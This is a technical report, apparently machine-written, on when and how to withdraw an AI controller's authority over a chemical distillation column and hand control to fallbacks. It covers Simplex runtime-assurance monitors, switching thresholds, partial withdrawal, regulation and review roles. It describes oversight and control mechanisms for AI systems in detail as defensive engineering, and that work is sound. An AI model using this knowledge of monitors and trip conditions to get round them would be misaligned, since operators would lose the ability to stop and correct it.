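Yan and colleagues first tested whether past incidents help to predict new ones. They compared two models that used the same background information, one of which also had a memory of past incidents. The first dataset held 163 sessions of coding agents working on five software projects. They fitted the models on 85 sessions and tested them on the other 78, which contained 52 incidents.

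Memory improved the prediction of when incidents occurred by 10.0 nats, with a 90% interval from 3.0 to 17.6. A nat is a unit of log-likelihood, and a gain of 10 nats over 52 incidents means that each incident was, on average, about 21% more probable under the better model. The gain for timing and type of incident together was 15.3 nats.

The second dataset covered 950 benchmark runs, in which agents carried out tasks whose goals conflicted with their constraints. Across 9,017 decisions, 270 of them failures, the gain from memory was 4.2 nats per 1,000 decisions, with an interval from 1.9 to 7.0.

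The first result is less secure than its interval suggests. On an earlier split with only 26 test sessions, the gain in timing was 1.9 nats and could have been zero. The researchers chose the larger test after exploring the data, and only eight of its 78 sessions contained more than one error. Clustering also does not prove that one error causes the next, since a difficult task can produce several errors, just as a bad batch of feed can on the column.

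The researchers then built a simulation in which control could pass between an autonomous AI and a person assisted by AI. They assumed a person's checking weakens clusters. A learning algorithm chose how hard to check and how urgently to switch. The score combines project quality with penalties for operating costs, risk and switching, and a higher score (closer to zero) is better.

| Policy | Score when the AI starts | Score when the person starts |
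|---|---|---|
| Switching, with the timing of past incidents | −93.6 | −94.7 |
| Switching, with only the number of past incidents | −95.0 | −97.2 |
| AI always in control | −98.1 | – |
| Person always in control | – | −96.0 |

An adaptive rule is not always better than a fixed one. When the person started, switching without the timing information did worse than never switching.

The share of time the person was in control depended heavily on the assumptions. In runs that started with the AI in control, this share was 0.9% with clustering at half its normal strength, 46% at normal strength and 74% at 1.5 times normal. Raising the fixed cost of human control from 75% to 125% of its normal value cut the share from 76% to 14%, and incidents rose from 5.1 to 6.2 per run.

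Quadrupling the handover fee cut the number of switches per run from 1.9 to 0.7 when the person started in control, and from 1.3 to 0.9 when the AI did, as the two-threshold rule predicts. The side that started in control tended to keep it.

Yan and colleagues did not test any of this in a plant. Their simulated supervisor learns of every incident immediately, whereas the column's engineers wait hours for a laboratory result and never check most adjustments. The algorithm also sets the probability of a switch rather than its exact time, and the researchers note that a critical incident may need an immediate override outside the model.

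### Published thresholds and the evidence for them

Some authors publish specific thresholds, mostly for office software and banking. The most detailed set is in tianpan.co's *The Autonomy Dial*, a practitioner's guide to AI features in software. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* discusses another set, from a 2026 article by Priya C, and points out that no measurement supports it. An answer on BankersOnline, a website for bank staff, describes an informal rule among US bank examiners.

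| Source | Threshold | Supporting data |
|---|---|---|
| tianpan.co | More authority if people accept over 90% of suggestions unchanged, confirm over 95% of actions unchanged or, at a higher level, intervene in under 1%; no increase if they accept under 70% of suggestions | None given |
| tianpan.co | Less authority after three errors of the same kind in a short time, or more than three severe errors in 24 hours | None given |
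| Priya C | More authority at about 95% of proposals approved unchanged | None given |
| *HAIF* | More authority after 3, 5 or 8 cycles, less after two bad ones; check 20% of output at first | None; the paper calls its numbers "informed estimates" |
| BankersOnline | Examiners look more closely when lenders override over 10% of credit scores | None; the rule is not in the written procedures |

The approval thresholds would not catch the AI's decline on the column. In the earlier override example, the share of adjustments that operators accepted rose from 95.9% to 97.8% as the AI got worse. The AI would pass a 95% test at both points, and by a wider margin when it was more dangerous. tianpan.co notes this risk and recommends seeded cases.

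A fixed count of errors means little unless we know how many adjustments engineers checked. If 1% of the AI's adjustments are wrong, engineers who check 20 a day will find three or more errors about once in 1,000 days. If they could check all 288, they would find at least three on more than half of all days. A three-error threshold would therefore almost never trigger in a plant that checks 20 adjustments and would trigger too often to be useful in one that checks all 288, although the AI is equally good in both.

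According to BankersOnline, examiners using the 10% rule for banks were looking for possible discrimination by lenders, not for a failing model, so the number is no guide to when an AI should lose authority.

Tasche (2012), in *Bounds for rating override rates*, asks whether 10% or 40% would count as a high override rate for a credit-rating model, and derives a limit from the model's estimated error rate instead of choosing a number. If overrides exist to correct wrong ratings, they should be no more common than wrong ratings. Tasche estimates the share of ratings that are wrong by sorting borrowers into "safe" and "risky" and calculating how often the model puts one in the wrong group, so a better model has a lower limit.

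This limit has a mathematical basis, but it assumes that people override the system only when it is wrong. With an error rate of 2%, the column's operators could override about 2% of adjustments before exceeding the limit. The cautious operators in the earlier example, who overrode 4.1%, would exceed it.

Other designs leave numbers unspecified. Weber and Taneja give a symbol for the correction rate at which an agent loses authority, but no value. *Soei* (2026), a scheme for coding agents, withdraws authority automatically when a measure passes its threshold, but several of its requirements refer only to a "target" without giving a number.

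A plant can fill in those values from its own costs and records. Engineers can replay a year of the column's data with several candidate thresholds and count the false alarms and days of delay each would have produced. They should then test the chosen threshold on a period not used to select it, since a threshold that closely fits chance variation in one year's data may do badly in the next.

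## Handing control back safely

A plant can withdraw an AI system's authority through an automatic trip or a planned step-down. In an automatic trip, software hands control to the fallback within seconds when the process gets too close to a hard limit, such as a maximum pressure. In a planned step-down, a supervisor reviews the error rate, operator overrides and drift alarms, then decides how much authority to withdraw and when.

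The column needs both an automatic trip and a human review of the evidence. The trip won't catch a steam setting that only wastes energy, but pressure can suddenly rise to its limit long before anyone has reviewed the evidence. The trip disconnects only the AI, and the separate safety system can still shut down the column if the fallback control also fails.

### The Simplex design

The Simplex architecture is a well-established design for automatic trips. It combines an advanced controller that engineers cannot fully verify, a simple controller they trust, and a monitor that switches between them. On the column, these are the AI, the conventional controller and a small separate program.

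The monitor only has to check whether a command would keep the plant within its stability margin, as Sha (2008) explains in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*. It rejects any command that might cause instability and allows the rest. It does not check whether the AI's setting is right, which may take a laboratory hours to establish. Sha's example is the Boeing 777, whose sophisticated flight controls have a backup based on the simpler controls of the older Boeing 747. The main controls should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the backup can handle. Likewise, the AI may not run the column in a cheaper way if the conventional controller could not recover from it.

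Suppose the safety system shuts the column down at 2.0 bar. When the conventional controller takes over, it cuts the steam, but the pressure keeps rising for a while, much as a braking car keeps moving. With each minute that passes, the rate of rise falls by 0.01 bar a minute. If p is the current pressure, r is its rate of rise and a is the slowdown of 0.01, then:

peak pressure = p + r²/(2a)

At 1.65 bar, with the pressure rising by 0.04 bar a minute, the peak would be 1.73 bar. If the pressure were rising twice as fast, it would climb four times as far, to 1.97 bar. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, illustrate the same idea with a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour, which has not hit the wall but can no longer stop in time.

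The monitor also needs a margin for what happens between its checks. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a common way to set it, using the fastest possible change in one time step. If the column's monitor checks every ten seconds, and the predicted peak can rise by at most 0.04 bar in that time, the monitor should switch when the prediction passes 1.96 bar. A trip then works as follows:

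1. The AI sets the steam too high, and the pressure starts to climb.
2. Every ten seconds, the monitor predicts how high the pressure would go if the conventional controller took over at once.
3. The prediction reaches 1.97 bar, so the monitor blocks the AI's settings and connects the conventional controller.
4. The controller cuts the steam, and the pressure peaks eight minutes later, just below the shutdown threshold.
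5. The AI stays disconnected until the plant meets a separate condition for its return.

A simple alarm at 1.9 bar would not work as well. If the pressure were rising by 0.08 bar a minute, the alarm would sound too late, because the pressure would peak at 2.22 bar. If it were rising by only 0.02 bar a minute, the alarm would disconnect the AI unnecessarily, because the pressure would stop at 1.92 bar anyway.

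### Finding the switching boundary

A real column has many interacting temperatures, flows and levels, so a single formula is rarely enough. Engineers can instead try to prove in advance which states are recoverable by finding a Lyapunov function, a quantity that behaves like stored energy and always falls while the trusted controller is running. If every state with a value below 1 is within the plant's limits, a plant that starts below 1 will stay within them. The monitor can then check a state very quickly, but the proof usually covers only part of the recoverable region.

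Reachability analysis calculates all the states that the plant could reach from its present one. It can cover more of the region, but each step encloses a curved set of possible states in a simpler shape that also includes states the plant can't reach, and this overestimate accumulates. The calculation is also often too slow to run while the plant is operating.

The monitor can also simulate the recovery at every check. It runs a model of the column under the conventional controller, starting from the current readings, and confirms that the column stays within its limits and ends in a state already known to be safe. Hobbs and colleagues point out that the forecast becomes less reliable as the simulated recovery gets longer. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) shows that checks during operation can replace advance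 proof that the fallback itself is safe. That would suit a plant whose fallback is model predictive control, which is hard to verify.

If the boundary is too cautious, the monitor disconnects the AI unnecessarily. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) reduces this problem by calculating safe regions for many conditions in advance and using the ones that fit the current situation. The monitor can also choose among several trusted controllers. In tests on a mobile robot, each decision took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst. A column could similarly have one boundary for light feed and another for heavy feed, although nobody has shown that the method scales to a process with so many variables.

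Needless trips can lead operators to switch a protection system off. Hobbs and colleagues describe a system on F-16 fighters that takes control from the pilot to avoid hitting the ground. In May 2016 it rescued a student who had passed out in a turn. The designers aimed to activate it only after an alert pilot would have pulled up. To find that point, they had pilots dive towards the ground and recover when they became uncomfortable. These tests led to a limit of 1.5 seconds before it would be too late to avoid the ground. One pilot warned that a single false activation would probably make pilots switch the system off.

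The F-16 system does not activate if equipment it relies on has failed, because it might otherwise roll the aircraft upside down and pull towards the ground. Similarly, a faulty pressure reading on the column could cause a needless trip or prevent a necessary one. The monitor should therefore have its own pressure sensor and check that the readings are plausible.

### Avoiding a jump in the settings

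A conventional controller typically calculates its setting from the current error and a running total of past errors:

setting = K × error + running total

Suppose the AI has set the steam at 10.6 tonnes an hour. The product's impurity is 0.1 percentage points above target, and K is 2 tonnes an hour per point, so the error contributes 0.2. If the running total is still 9.2 from when the controller was last in control, the controller will set the steam at 9.4. Switching over would immediately cut the steam by 1.2 tonnes an hour and disturb the column.

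To prevent this, software resets the total to 10.6 − 0.2 = 10.4 just before the handover. The controller then starts at 10.6 and moves gradually towards its own setting. Engineers call this bumpless transfer. It is right for a planned step down, but it can be wrong for a trip. If the steam setting is driving up the pressure, the fallback has to cut that setting immediately.

The plant can also blend the two controllers by using a weighted average of their settings and shifting the weight from the AI to the fallback. With three-quarters of the weight on the AI's 10.6 and a quarter on the fallback's 9.8, the steam would be 10.4. Jäger and colleagues warn that the two controllers can cancel each other out. For example, if the AI increases steam and reduces reflux while the fallback does the reverse, the average may change neither. Safety is also harder to prove for a blend than for either controller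 alone.

Rapid switching between the AI and the fallback is another hazard. If the AI returns as soon as the predicted peak drops below 1.96 bar, it may push the pressure up again and trip within minutes, which disturbs the column and wears out valves. Hobbs and colleagues contrast this "unlatched" arrangement with a "latched" one, in which the fallback stays in control until the plant meets a separate release condition, such as a person's approval. The column should use a latched trip, because someone needs to find out why a setting nearly caused a shutdown before the AI resumes control.

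### Withdrawing part of the authority

A planned step down can leave the AI with the work it still does well.

| Partial withdrawal | On the column | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Narrower limits | The AI keeps the steam between 9.5 and 10.5 tonnes an hour and changes it by at most 0.1 at a time | A new feed needs a setting outside the range |
| Fewer variables | The operator sets the steam and the AI sets the reflux | The AI uses too much reflux to compensate for steam it can't change |
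| Excluded operating states | The AI disconnects during startups and for six hours after a feed change | Handovers come when the operator is busiest |
| Approval required again | The operator approves any steam change above 0.2 tonnes an hour | Many small changes add up to a large one without approval |

Limiting the size of each change gives people time to react. If the AI can change the steam flow by only 0.1 tonnes per hour every five minutes, even an AI that is consistently wrong needs an hour to change it by 1.2 tonnes per hour. Without that limit, the AI could move the flow from one end of its range to the other in a single adjustment.

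Requiring approval only for larger changes also keeps the workload manageable. If one adjustment in ten exceeds 0.2 tonnes an hour, the operator gets about 14 requests in a twelve-hour shift instead of 144. To stop small changes from adding up to a large one without approval, the software should measure each change from the last setting the operator approved.

When engineers remove a variable such as steam from the AI's control, they have to mark it as fixed in the AI's software. Otherwise the AI will calculate its reflux settings as if it could still change the steam, and those settings will be wrong.

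Software can also limit the AI one command at a time. A safety filter changes an unsafe command only as much as necessary, for example by reducing a request for 10.8 tonnes an hour to 10.5. Hobbs and colleagues recommend such filters as a way to avoid abrupt switching, but Jäger and colleagues warn that a filter can turn on and off rapidly near the safety boundary.

### Google's data-centre cooling

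In 2016, Google introduced an AI that recommended cooling settings for its data centres. Operators vetted the recommendations and carried them out by hand. MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018) reports energy savings of around 40% in cooling. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) reports that operators found the recommendations took too much effort to carry out and asked whether the savings were possible without that work.

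In 2018 Google announced that its AI was controlling data centre cooling directly under operators' supervision, a move from level 2 to level 4. Every five minutes, the system reads thousands of sensors, predicts how different actions would affect energy use and temperature, and sends the selected action from the cloud to the data centre.

Gamble and Gao list eight safeguards. Two act before a setting reaches the equipment:

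- The AI discards actions in which it has low confidence.
- Software in the cloud checks the remaining actions against limits set by the operators, and the local control system checks them again against its own.

Software continuously watches for violations of the safety limits, and the cloud and the data centre stay in constant communication. Four other safeguards cover the handover. A violation automatically puts the system in a neutral state, control transfers smoothly to prevent sudden changes, conventional rules are ready as a backup, and an operator can override the AI or leave AI control at any time.

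This arrangement resembles the Simplex design, and the local check is especially useful because it does not depend on the AI or its cloud software. But as described, the arrangement responds to violations after they happen, while a Simplex monitor switches to the trusted controller while that controller can still recover the system.

Google also kept the AI within a narrow operating range, accepting smaller savings, and planned to widen the range later. Direct control improved energy efficiency by 12% at launch and by about 30% nine months later. These figures may not use the same baseline as the 40% for recommendations, so the difference does not measure the savings lost to the narrower range. Gamble and Gao, who worked on the project, do not report how often the system fell back to the neutral state or how well those handovers went.

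### Fallbacks in chemical plants

The closest real case to our column is at ENEOS Materials' plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, where an AI controls two valves on a distillation column that produces butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber. According to Yokogawa's *“A world's first” is now routine*, engineers trained the AI on a simulator, and operators then entered its proposed settings by hand. In January 2022 the AI took direct control for 35 days, and it later became a routine part of the plant's operation.

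Staff describe the fallback as stopping the AI and returning to the normal control system, with the safety equipment still in place. However, neither conventional controls nor advanced process control could run the two valves the AI now controls well enough, so operators had always adjusted them by hand. Stopping the AI therefore gives operators back a difficult manual job. One staff member said a person cannot operate both valves at once, as the AI does.

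During the 35 days, several operators phoned a colleague to ask if they could stop the AI, because it was moving the valves in ways they had not expected. Yokogawa presents this as early nervousness that later passed. The calls also suggest that some operators were unsure whether they were allowed to stop the AI. In an emergency, a phone call could waste minutes. A plant should decide in advance that the operator on duty can stop the AI without asking anyone.

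If a new version of the AI does not work, the plant's staff can also return to the previous one. This helps after a bad software update, but it may not help if the column itself has changed, because the older model may be equally unsuited to it.

An AI has controlled a crude oil distillation unit at a refinery in Kawasaki since January 2024. According to Preferred Networks' *ENEOS and PFN Begin World's First AI-Based Autonomous Operation* (2024), the AI monitors 24 key operating factors and adjusts 13 valves at the same time, work that used to require operators with years of experience. The announcement does not specify who or what would control the valves if the AI stopped.

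Yokogawa (2025) reports that, in early results, the Fadhili gas plant used 10–15% less steam and amine (the liquid that absorbs the acid gas), with far less manual intervention by operators. The plant kept its existing safety functions, but the announcement does not describe how operators would take over the unit or whether they practise it.

Hydrocarbon Processing's *Honeywell introduces Experion Cognition to deliver autonomous control room operations* (2026) describes Honeywell's newer system at Borouge, in which AI agents act for the operator to resolve abnormal situations, partly so that less experienced people can run a plant. If the agents failed during an upset, those people might have to solve a problem they had seldom handled themselves.

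### When the handover adds risk

Operators lose daily practice when an AI does their work, and the fallback to manual control depends on that practice. In Hydrocarbon Processing's *The Impact of AI on Industry* (2023), a Yokogawa executive says that the Yokkaichi valves used to need manual intervention around the clock, but that the operator had nothing to do once the AI took over.

Research in aviation and other highly automated fields links long reliance on automation to weaker manual skills. When an automated aid fails, people can perform worse than if they had never had it. The loss of skill is easy to overlook because results often improve while the automation works. No one seems to have made comparable measurements across chemical plants that use AI.

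The column's operator would probably remember how to change the steam, but may find it harder to remember how much steam a heavy feed needs or how long to wait before judging the result. In the simulated formaldehyde plant described earlier, students with AI support scored lower on situational awareness than those without it. They might therefore have been slower to take over if the AI had been switched off, but the experiment didn't test this.

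If a person is the fallback, the switching boundary has to allow for reaction time. With t for the minutes before the operator acts, the peak becomes:

peak pressure = p + r × t + r²/(2a)

If the pressure is 1.65 bar and rising by 0.04 bar a minute, an operator who needs ten minutes to understand the problem would let it reach 2.13 bar, and the safety system would shut the column down. The conventional controller would have stopped the rise at 1.73 bar. A plant that relies on an operator to take over therefore has to keep the AI much further from its limits, or have an automatic controller stabilise the column until the operator is ready.

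A shared fault can also leave one operator running several units at once. Suppose a single server runs the AI on six columns and one operator supervises them all. If the server fails, matching the AI's pace by hand would take 72 sets of adjustments an hour. Alarms add to the load. Oil & Gas Journal's *Digitalization paying off for Rompetrol's Petromidia refinery* cites guidance that an operator should get no more than one alarm every ten minutes in steady operation. The Petromidia refinery, in Romania, used to generate more than two million alarms a month in normal operation, or about 46 a minute across the site, before a clean-up cut the total to under 50,000. Operators at a plant with that many alarms on an ordinary day have little attention left for a sudden handover.

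The fallback may also be tuned for an older version of the plant. Suppose the column's exchanger has fouled since engineers last tuned the conventional controller, and the controller now slows a rise in pressure only half as quickly. At 1.65 bar and a rise of 0.08 bar a minute, the true peak would be 2.29 bar. The monitor, still using the old figure, would predict 1.97 bar and switch far too late. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha warn in *RSimplex* that a physical failure can change a system so much that the original Simplex design no longer works. When engineers retrain the AI because the column has changed, they should also retest the conventional controller and the monitor.

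Finally, a planned step down can come at a bad time. In the earlier cost example, leaving a worsened AI in charge for a week cost an extra €160,000, or about €950 an hour. Suppose the column is in an upset that should last two hours, and a handover now would raise the chance of a €100,000 shutdown from 1% to 5%. Waiting would cost about €1,900, while handing over now would add €4,000 in expected losses, so it is better to wait. This holds only if the AI is not making the upset worse, and the automatic trip has to stay active in the meantime.

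### Drills and scheduled manual running

Official guidance calls for failsafes, but a written procedure does not show that operators can run the column without the AI. A plant can test this with a desk exercise, in which the shift talks through a failure. This costs little and reveals gaps, such as confusion over who may stop the AI. A simulator lets operators practise dangerous upsets if it matches the current plant. Only a live test shows whether the switch, the fallback and the people work together on the real column.

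A live drill should start when the column is steady and an experienced supervisor is present. The supervisor disconnects the AI, and engineers record any jump in the settings and how long the column takes to become stable within its limits. The plant could set a target of 30 minutes for this. Operators should know who will call off the drill, and at what pressure or purity.

In the cost example, running the column without the AI costs €40,000 a week, or about €2,900 per twelve-hour shift. If each of five crews practises this for one shift every three months, the plant pays about €57,000 a year. Suppose the column has four unplanned handovers a year, and practice cuts the chance that each one ends in a €100,000 shutdown from 20% to 5%. The practice then saves €60,000 a year, slightly more than it costs. With only two unplanned handovers a year, it would save €30,000, less than it costs, and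 the plant might do more of the training in a simulator.

After 20 successful drills in a year, the true failure rate could still be almost 14%, as with 20 error-free laboratory checks. Recording how long each recovery takes gives engineers more information than counting passes and failures. If the average rises from 12 minutes to 25, the crews are losing practice or the fallback needs tuning, even though every drill met the 30-minute target.

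If the plant chooses the dates of these shifts at random, and postpones one only when the column is unstable, it can also use them to estimate what it loses by running without a healthy AI. This loss is the cost C in the withdrawal threshold, which engineers would otherwise have to guess. The difference in steam use and product quality between shifts with and without the AI gives a fair estimate, because random dates largely avoid the bias that arises when operators switch a controller off mainly during upsets.

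## Who reviews the signals and how authority is restored

After a handover, someone has to find out what went wrong and decide when the AI may resume its work. Official texts give companies some duties in this process but let them set most of the thresholds and procedures.

### The 2025 joint guidance

The most directly relevant text is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US cybersecurity agency CISA published with eight partner agencies. It advises operators of power, water and other essential services to set thresholds for switching back to non-AI systems, for example when the AI's outputs fall below performance or safety limits.

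CISA and ASD's ACSC also recommend logging the AI's decisions under its own identity. Investigators could then tell whether the AI or an operator had set the column's steam at 10.3 tonnes an hour. Operators, vendors and governance boards should meet regularly to discuss results. Contracts should let the operator disable AI features under agreed conditions, and vendors should disclose any sign that their AI can give improper advice.

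The guidance is voluntary and gives no number for when to withdraw authority. Its only numerical targets are for a fictional AI that predicts generator failures, which should cut downtime by 25% and maintenance costs by 15%. The only requirement for false alarms is that they are "rare" and useful to the operator.

### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act's legal duties on oversight and monitoring apply only to systems it classes as high-risk. Its *Article 14*, on human oversight, requires suppliers to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can detect anomalies, disregard or reverse the output, and stop the system in a safe state.

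The European Commission's *Article 26* covers the company that uses the AI. The company must monitor the system and appoint overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. It must also keep any input data it controls relevant and representative, so unmanaged input drift could put it in breach. If it has reason to think that normal use may present a risk, it must suspend use and inform the supplier and the authorities without undue delay. The article does not mention intermediate steps, so moving an AI from level 4 to level 2 might not count as suspending it.

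Companies must keep the AI's logs for at least six months. Six months is too short for a column that fouls slowly, because the baseline records could be deleted before engineers can see the decline. A year of the column's adjustments is only about 105,000 records, which take little space to store.

The European Commission's *Article 72* requires suppliers to collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's lifetime. The Commission must publish guidance on monitoring plans, including a template, by 2 September 2027.

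Legislators postponed many of these duties in 2026. According to Holistic AI's *Article 113*, Articles 14 and 26 now apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. Article 72 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, but it should have little effect before the later dates because the rules that define a high-risk system do not apply until then. One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, lists only one finished standard for high-risk systems, on quality management.

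The column's AI would probably fall outside these duties. The amendments in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) exclude AI used solely for purposes unrelated to safety, such as optimisation or automation, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The AI on the column saves steam, while a separate system protects against high pressure. The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) leaves the supplier to determine whether a system's purpose is to reduce risk. Suppliers therefore have a reason to describe their products as optimisers, but that description does not exclude a product whose failure would endanger health and safety.

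Critical infrastructure is a narrow category too. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a law firm's briefing on the Commission's draft guidelines, explains that the AI must serve a safety function in digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity, and that the authorities must have designated the company as critical. An AI that detects anomalies in grid stability data would qualify, but one that forecasts electricity demand would not if other systems handle the core safety functions. Cooley (2026) reports that most of the high-risk rules no longer apply directly to AI in machinery and that the Commission will set requirements for it under the EU's machinery law.

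McCann FitzGerald notes that high-risk systems already in use before December 2027 stay outside the Act unless their design changes significantly, with a separate deadline for public authorities. A company that withdraws an AI system's authority and then redesigns the system could therefore bring it under the Act for the first time. This might tempt some companies to make a smaller repair than the system needs.

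### Older rules for plants and reactors

The US process safety standard of 1992, which covers plants that hold large quantities of dangerous chemicals, also affects how an AI system's authority can be withdrawn. Before changing technology, equipment or procedures, a company has to assess the safety effects and train the affected workers. If the column's approved procedures already include every authority level and the fallback, an operator can reduce the AI's authority immediately without starting a new assessment. The company would need a new assessment before using a retrained model.

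US nuclear licences offer a useful model for thresholds because they contain "limiting conditions for operation", which specify the minimum equipment performance needed for safe running. If a plant fails to meet one, its operators must shut the reactor down or take a remedial action that the licence allows, often within a fixed time. A rule for the column could say that if the laboratory completes fewer than ten checks a day for three days, the AI moves to level 3 within eight hours. The rule would apply even if the AI were working perfectly, because staff would have too few checks to confirm it.

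### Safety performance indicators

UL 4600, a US safety standard written mainly for self-driving vehicles, requires a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that the system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Monitoring relies on safety performance indicators, each of which is a measurement with a threshold that tests whether one of the argument's claims still holds.

An ordinary performance indicator, such as steam saved per day, can be excellent while a claim in the safety case is false. Suppose the column's safety case claims that the trip's monitor can predict the peak pressure after a handover to within 0.03 bar. The monitor assumes that the conventional controller reduces the rate of pressure rise by 0.01 bar per minute every minute. The indicator for this claim is the difference between the actual and predicted peaks, which engineers calculate after every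 handover.

One day the operator disconnects the AI when the pressure is 1.50 bar and rising by 0.04 bar a minute. The prediction is:

1.50 + 0.04² / (2 × 0.01) = 1.58 bar

The pressure actually peaks at 1.66 bar because fouling has halved the controller's effect. Nothing dangerous happens, and the pressure stays far below the 2.0 bar shutdown threshold. But the 0.08 bar difference violates the indicator and reopens the claim. Engineers have to correct the monitor's assumption or retune the controller, and reconsider every other claim that relied on that assumption. Until they finish, the plant can make the monitor switch earlier or withdraw the AI's authority over the steam.

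Other claims can use measurements that the plant already makes.

| Claim in the safety case | Indicator | Violation |
|---|---|---|
| The conventional controller can recover the column | Actual minus predicted peak pressure after a handover | More than 0.03 bar |
| The AI's error rate stays close to 1% | CUSUM of random laboratory checks | The sum reaches 4 |
| Operators catch at least half of the AI's errors at level 3 | Seeded cases caught, out of the last 40 | 14 or fewer |
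| The AI acts only on feeds like those in its training data | Minutes at level 4 with an unfamiliar feed | Any |

For the third indicator, operators who catch half of the errors on average would catch 14 or fewer out of 40 only 4% of the time. Companies have to choose such numbers themselves, because UL 4600 does not supply them. The method also tests only written claims, so if the safety case never mentions the steam meter, no indicator will show that the meter has failed.

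### California as an outside authority

A regulator can withdraw an AI system's authority when the company running it has not. On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then started to pull over, dragging her about six metres.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and commercial service 22 days later. It judged the cars unsafe for public operation and found that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise kept its permit to test with a safety driver, so its cars went from level 5 to level 4 on the control ladder.

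The suspension followed a single event rather than a rising error rate, and it depended on the DMV learning what had happened. Cruise later admitted to giving a federal regulator a false report that left out the dragging. A regulator that relies on a company's summary can miss the most important fact, so it needs access to the original recordings and logs.

The DMV had tried a partial withdrawal that August. After a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, the agency asked Cruise to halve its fleet during the investigation, and the company agreed. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) describes rules that let the agency restrict fleet size, location, speed and the weather in which vehicles operate when public safety requires it. A chemical company could similarly limit how many columns the AI runs,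 which feeds and operating states it handles, and how far it may move a setting at once.

California also makes companies earn authority in stages. They test with a safety driver, then without one, and only then apply for commercial service. They have to prepare a safety case and complete 50,000 miles at each testing stage, or 500,000 for heavy vehicles. By the rule of three, 50,000 miles without a crash is compatible with an average of one crash every 17,000 miles. Fatal crashes by human drivers in the US are tens of millions of miles apart, so the required mileage is too low to show that a driverless car has no more of them, and the safety case has to supply the rest of the evidence.

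Cruise began returning its cars to the road in Arizona in 2024, first with people driving them and then with the software driving under supervision. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December, before Cruise had regained its driverless permits in California.

### Few documented withdrawals in industry

Public accounts of a plant reducing an AI's authority because of errors, overrides or drift are very rare. In the nearest cases, operators at Yokkaichi phoned to ask whether they could stop the AI, and operators at the car-parts factory overrode some newly deployed controllers. Neither account describes a formal review or how the AI's authority was restored. There is a longer and larger record of process controllers being switched off, but it consists mostly of surveys and vendors' estimates.

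Companies have little reason to report that they withdrew an AI system's authority. Most accounts of industrial AI come from suppliers and their customers, who announce launches and savings. The EU AI Act requires a company that suspends a high-risk system to inform the supplier and the authorities, but not the public. Because so few reports are available, it is unclear whether withdrawals are rare or just unpublished, and a plant cannot base its thresholds on other plants' experience.

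A plant can at least keep its own records. For each withdrawal, it should note which signal came first, the levels before and after, the cause, the cost and the date of restoration. After ten or twenty cases, engineers could estimate how often each alarm had been correct, which they need to calculate withdrawal probabilities.

### Who decides

The person who notices a problem is often not the best person to judge when it is over. Stopping the AI has to be quick and easy, but restoring its authority can wait for evidence. The plant that runs the column could divide the decisions as follows.

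| Decision | Who makes it | What they need |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the AI or lower its level | The operator on duty, the shift supervisor or the automatic trip | Nothing in advance; the operator records a reason afterwards |
| Declare a false alarm | A process engineer and someone outside the AI team | A specific explanation for the alarm |
| Approve a repair | The engineer responsible for the column | Test results from before and after |
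| Restore a level | The operations manager, with the agreement of a safety engineer | The evidence set for that level |

The vendor supplies data, explanations and repairs, but has no vote on restoring the system's authority. In a small plant, one person may hold several of these roles. An engineer from another site can then review the evidence by phone, which takes a few hours and doesn't require a new position.

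After the AI's authority is withdrawn, engineers should first copy its software version, its limits, its recent inputs and the settings it calculated, before anyone restarts or retrains it. Otherwise they may never find out whether a software update caused the problem.

The supervisor then names a person to lead the review and sets a date for the decision. Without a date, a temporary reduction can become permanent, as happened with the narrowed limits on process controllers. If engineers have not found a cause by that date, the AI should stay at the lower level and the operations manager should set a new date. Restoring authority automatically on the original date would give people a reason to investigate slowly.

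### Sorting the cause

Engineers can sort most causes into four groups: sensor, plant, model and people.

| Cause | Test | Result that points to it |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Compare the reading with a second instrument or a reference sample | The two disagree |
| Plant | Compare the steam needed now with the steam needed in the baseline, for the same feed and purity | The column needs a different amount |
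| Model | Rerun the AI on saved baseline inputs | Its settings differ from the saved ones |
| People | Compare shifts and insert seeded cases | Overrides or the catch rate have changed, but the AI's error rate has not |

The sensor test should come first, because a bad reading can invalidate the other tests. Suppose the column used to need 10.0 tonnes of steam an hour for a certain feed and now appears to need 10.4. Corroded trays could explain this, but so could a steam meter that reads 4% too high. The steam condenses as it heats the column, so engineers can check the meter by measuring the flow of water leaving the exchanger. If that is also 10.4 tonnes an hour, the meter is right and the column has changed.

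Rerunning the AI on the logged inputs takes only minutes, and most controllers should produce the same settings as before if the software hasn't changed. If the column's AI now calculates 10.3 where the log shows 10.0, someone has altered the model, its configuration or its limits. If the settings match, the software is unchanged, but the AI may still be wrong because it is receiving inputs unlike its training data. Comparing the recent inputs with that data can reveal this.

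There may be more than one cause. An operator who doesn't trust a new sensor may override the AI more often, so a people problem and a sensor problem appear together. After each repair, engineers should repeat the failed test and check that the original alarm would not have sounded with the repair in place.

### Repair and a new baseline

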